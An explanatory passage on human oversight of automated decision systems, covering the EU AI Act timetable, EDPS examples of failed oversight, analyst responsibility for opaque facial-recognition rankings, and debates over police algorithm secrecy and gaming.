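Under the Act's original timetable, Articles 13 and 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and credit scoring. An organisation should therefore check which date applies to its system.

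### False assumptions about human oversight

Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch the system's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warned about this in September 2025. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out common assumptions about oversight and gives cases in which they failed:

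| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The person can override the system | Advisers in Polish job centres could change the category that an algorithm gave a job seeker, but some managers discouraged or forbade it |
| The person will try to prevent harm | Australian officials were supposed to review automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded quantity over accuracy |
| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong recommendations led to worse choices of antidepressant |
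| The person can make up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it |

The EDPS picked these cases to illustrate failures, so they can't show how often oversight works, but they do show that an overseer needs more than information. The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: the overseer must have a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to use their own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. Better observability helps mainly with access to information. An adviser in a Polish job centre who understood the algorithm perfectly could still have had to keep the category it assigned.

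### Responsibility without insight

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only for what they could control and could have known about. The Jacksonville analyst had some control, because she chose which photograph to send to the officers. But she could not find out why the software had put it first, so it would be unfair to blame her if the ranking was wrong. An analyst would deserve blame for describing such a ranking as stronger evidence than she had reason to think it was.

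An analyst who could have looked up the maximum number of stars is partly responsible for not knowing it. But even a diligent analyst can't uncover a calculation that the vendor keeps secret.

Even if analysts can plead ignorance, people can still answer for a mistake, because someone can be answerable without being to blame. The analyst can say which photograph she searched with, what she checked, and what she couldn't find out. The vendor can answer for the ranking, and her managers for choosing software that their staff couldn't question. The EDPS similarly warns organisations not to add a person to a process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

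McMahon wants analysts to remain accountable for their assessments and able to explain them. This is fair only if an analyst may refuse to endorse a result she can't explain, or pass it on as an unverified lead, without risking her job.

### Secrecy and gaming

Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers who know that a detector raises an alert at 100 failed logins an hour can stop at 99. For *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from UK police organisations and six from companies in early 2022. One interviewee thought offenders could exploit a tool that predicts whether the police will solve a crime, because it depends on so little evidence that a careful offender could avoid leaving it. The same person didn't expect anyone to game a tool for assessing domestic abuse, since emotions usually run too high. Other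 interviewees worried about revealing covert methods, and some expected suppliers to protect their trade secrets.

These reasons justify keeping details from offenders or competitors, but not from the analyst who has to answer for the result. Several of the people interviewed by Zilka and colleagues favoured tiered disclosure, with only part of the information made public. The interviewees were volunteers, so they may have been more open to transparency than most of their colleagues.

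Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that organisations can also cite gaming and trade secrets to mask self-interest. For example, an agency might cite gaming to hide how often its software is wrong. Cofone and Strandburg would presume in favour of more disclosure when results differ strongly between social groups or errors mostly go in one direction. They conclude that secrecy is justified much less often than people assume, because an organisation can disclose information in stages, in part, or only to certain audiences.

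Such an arrangement could have helped Willie Lynch when he asked to see the other candidates. A judge could have examined the photographs privately and decided whether the defence should have them, much as the EU Court requires when a company claims a trade secret.
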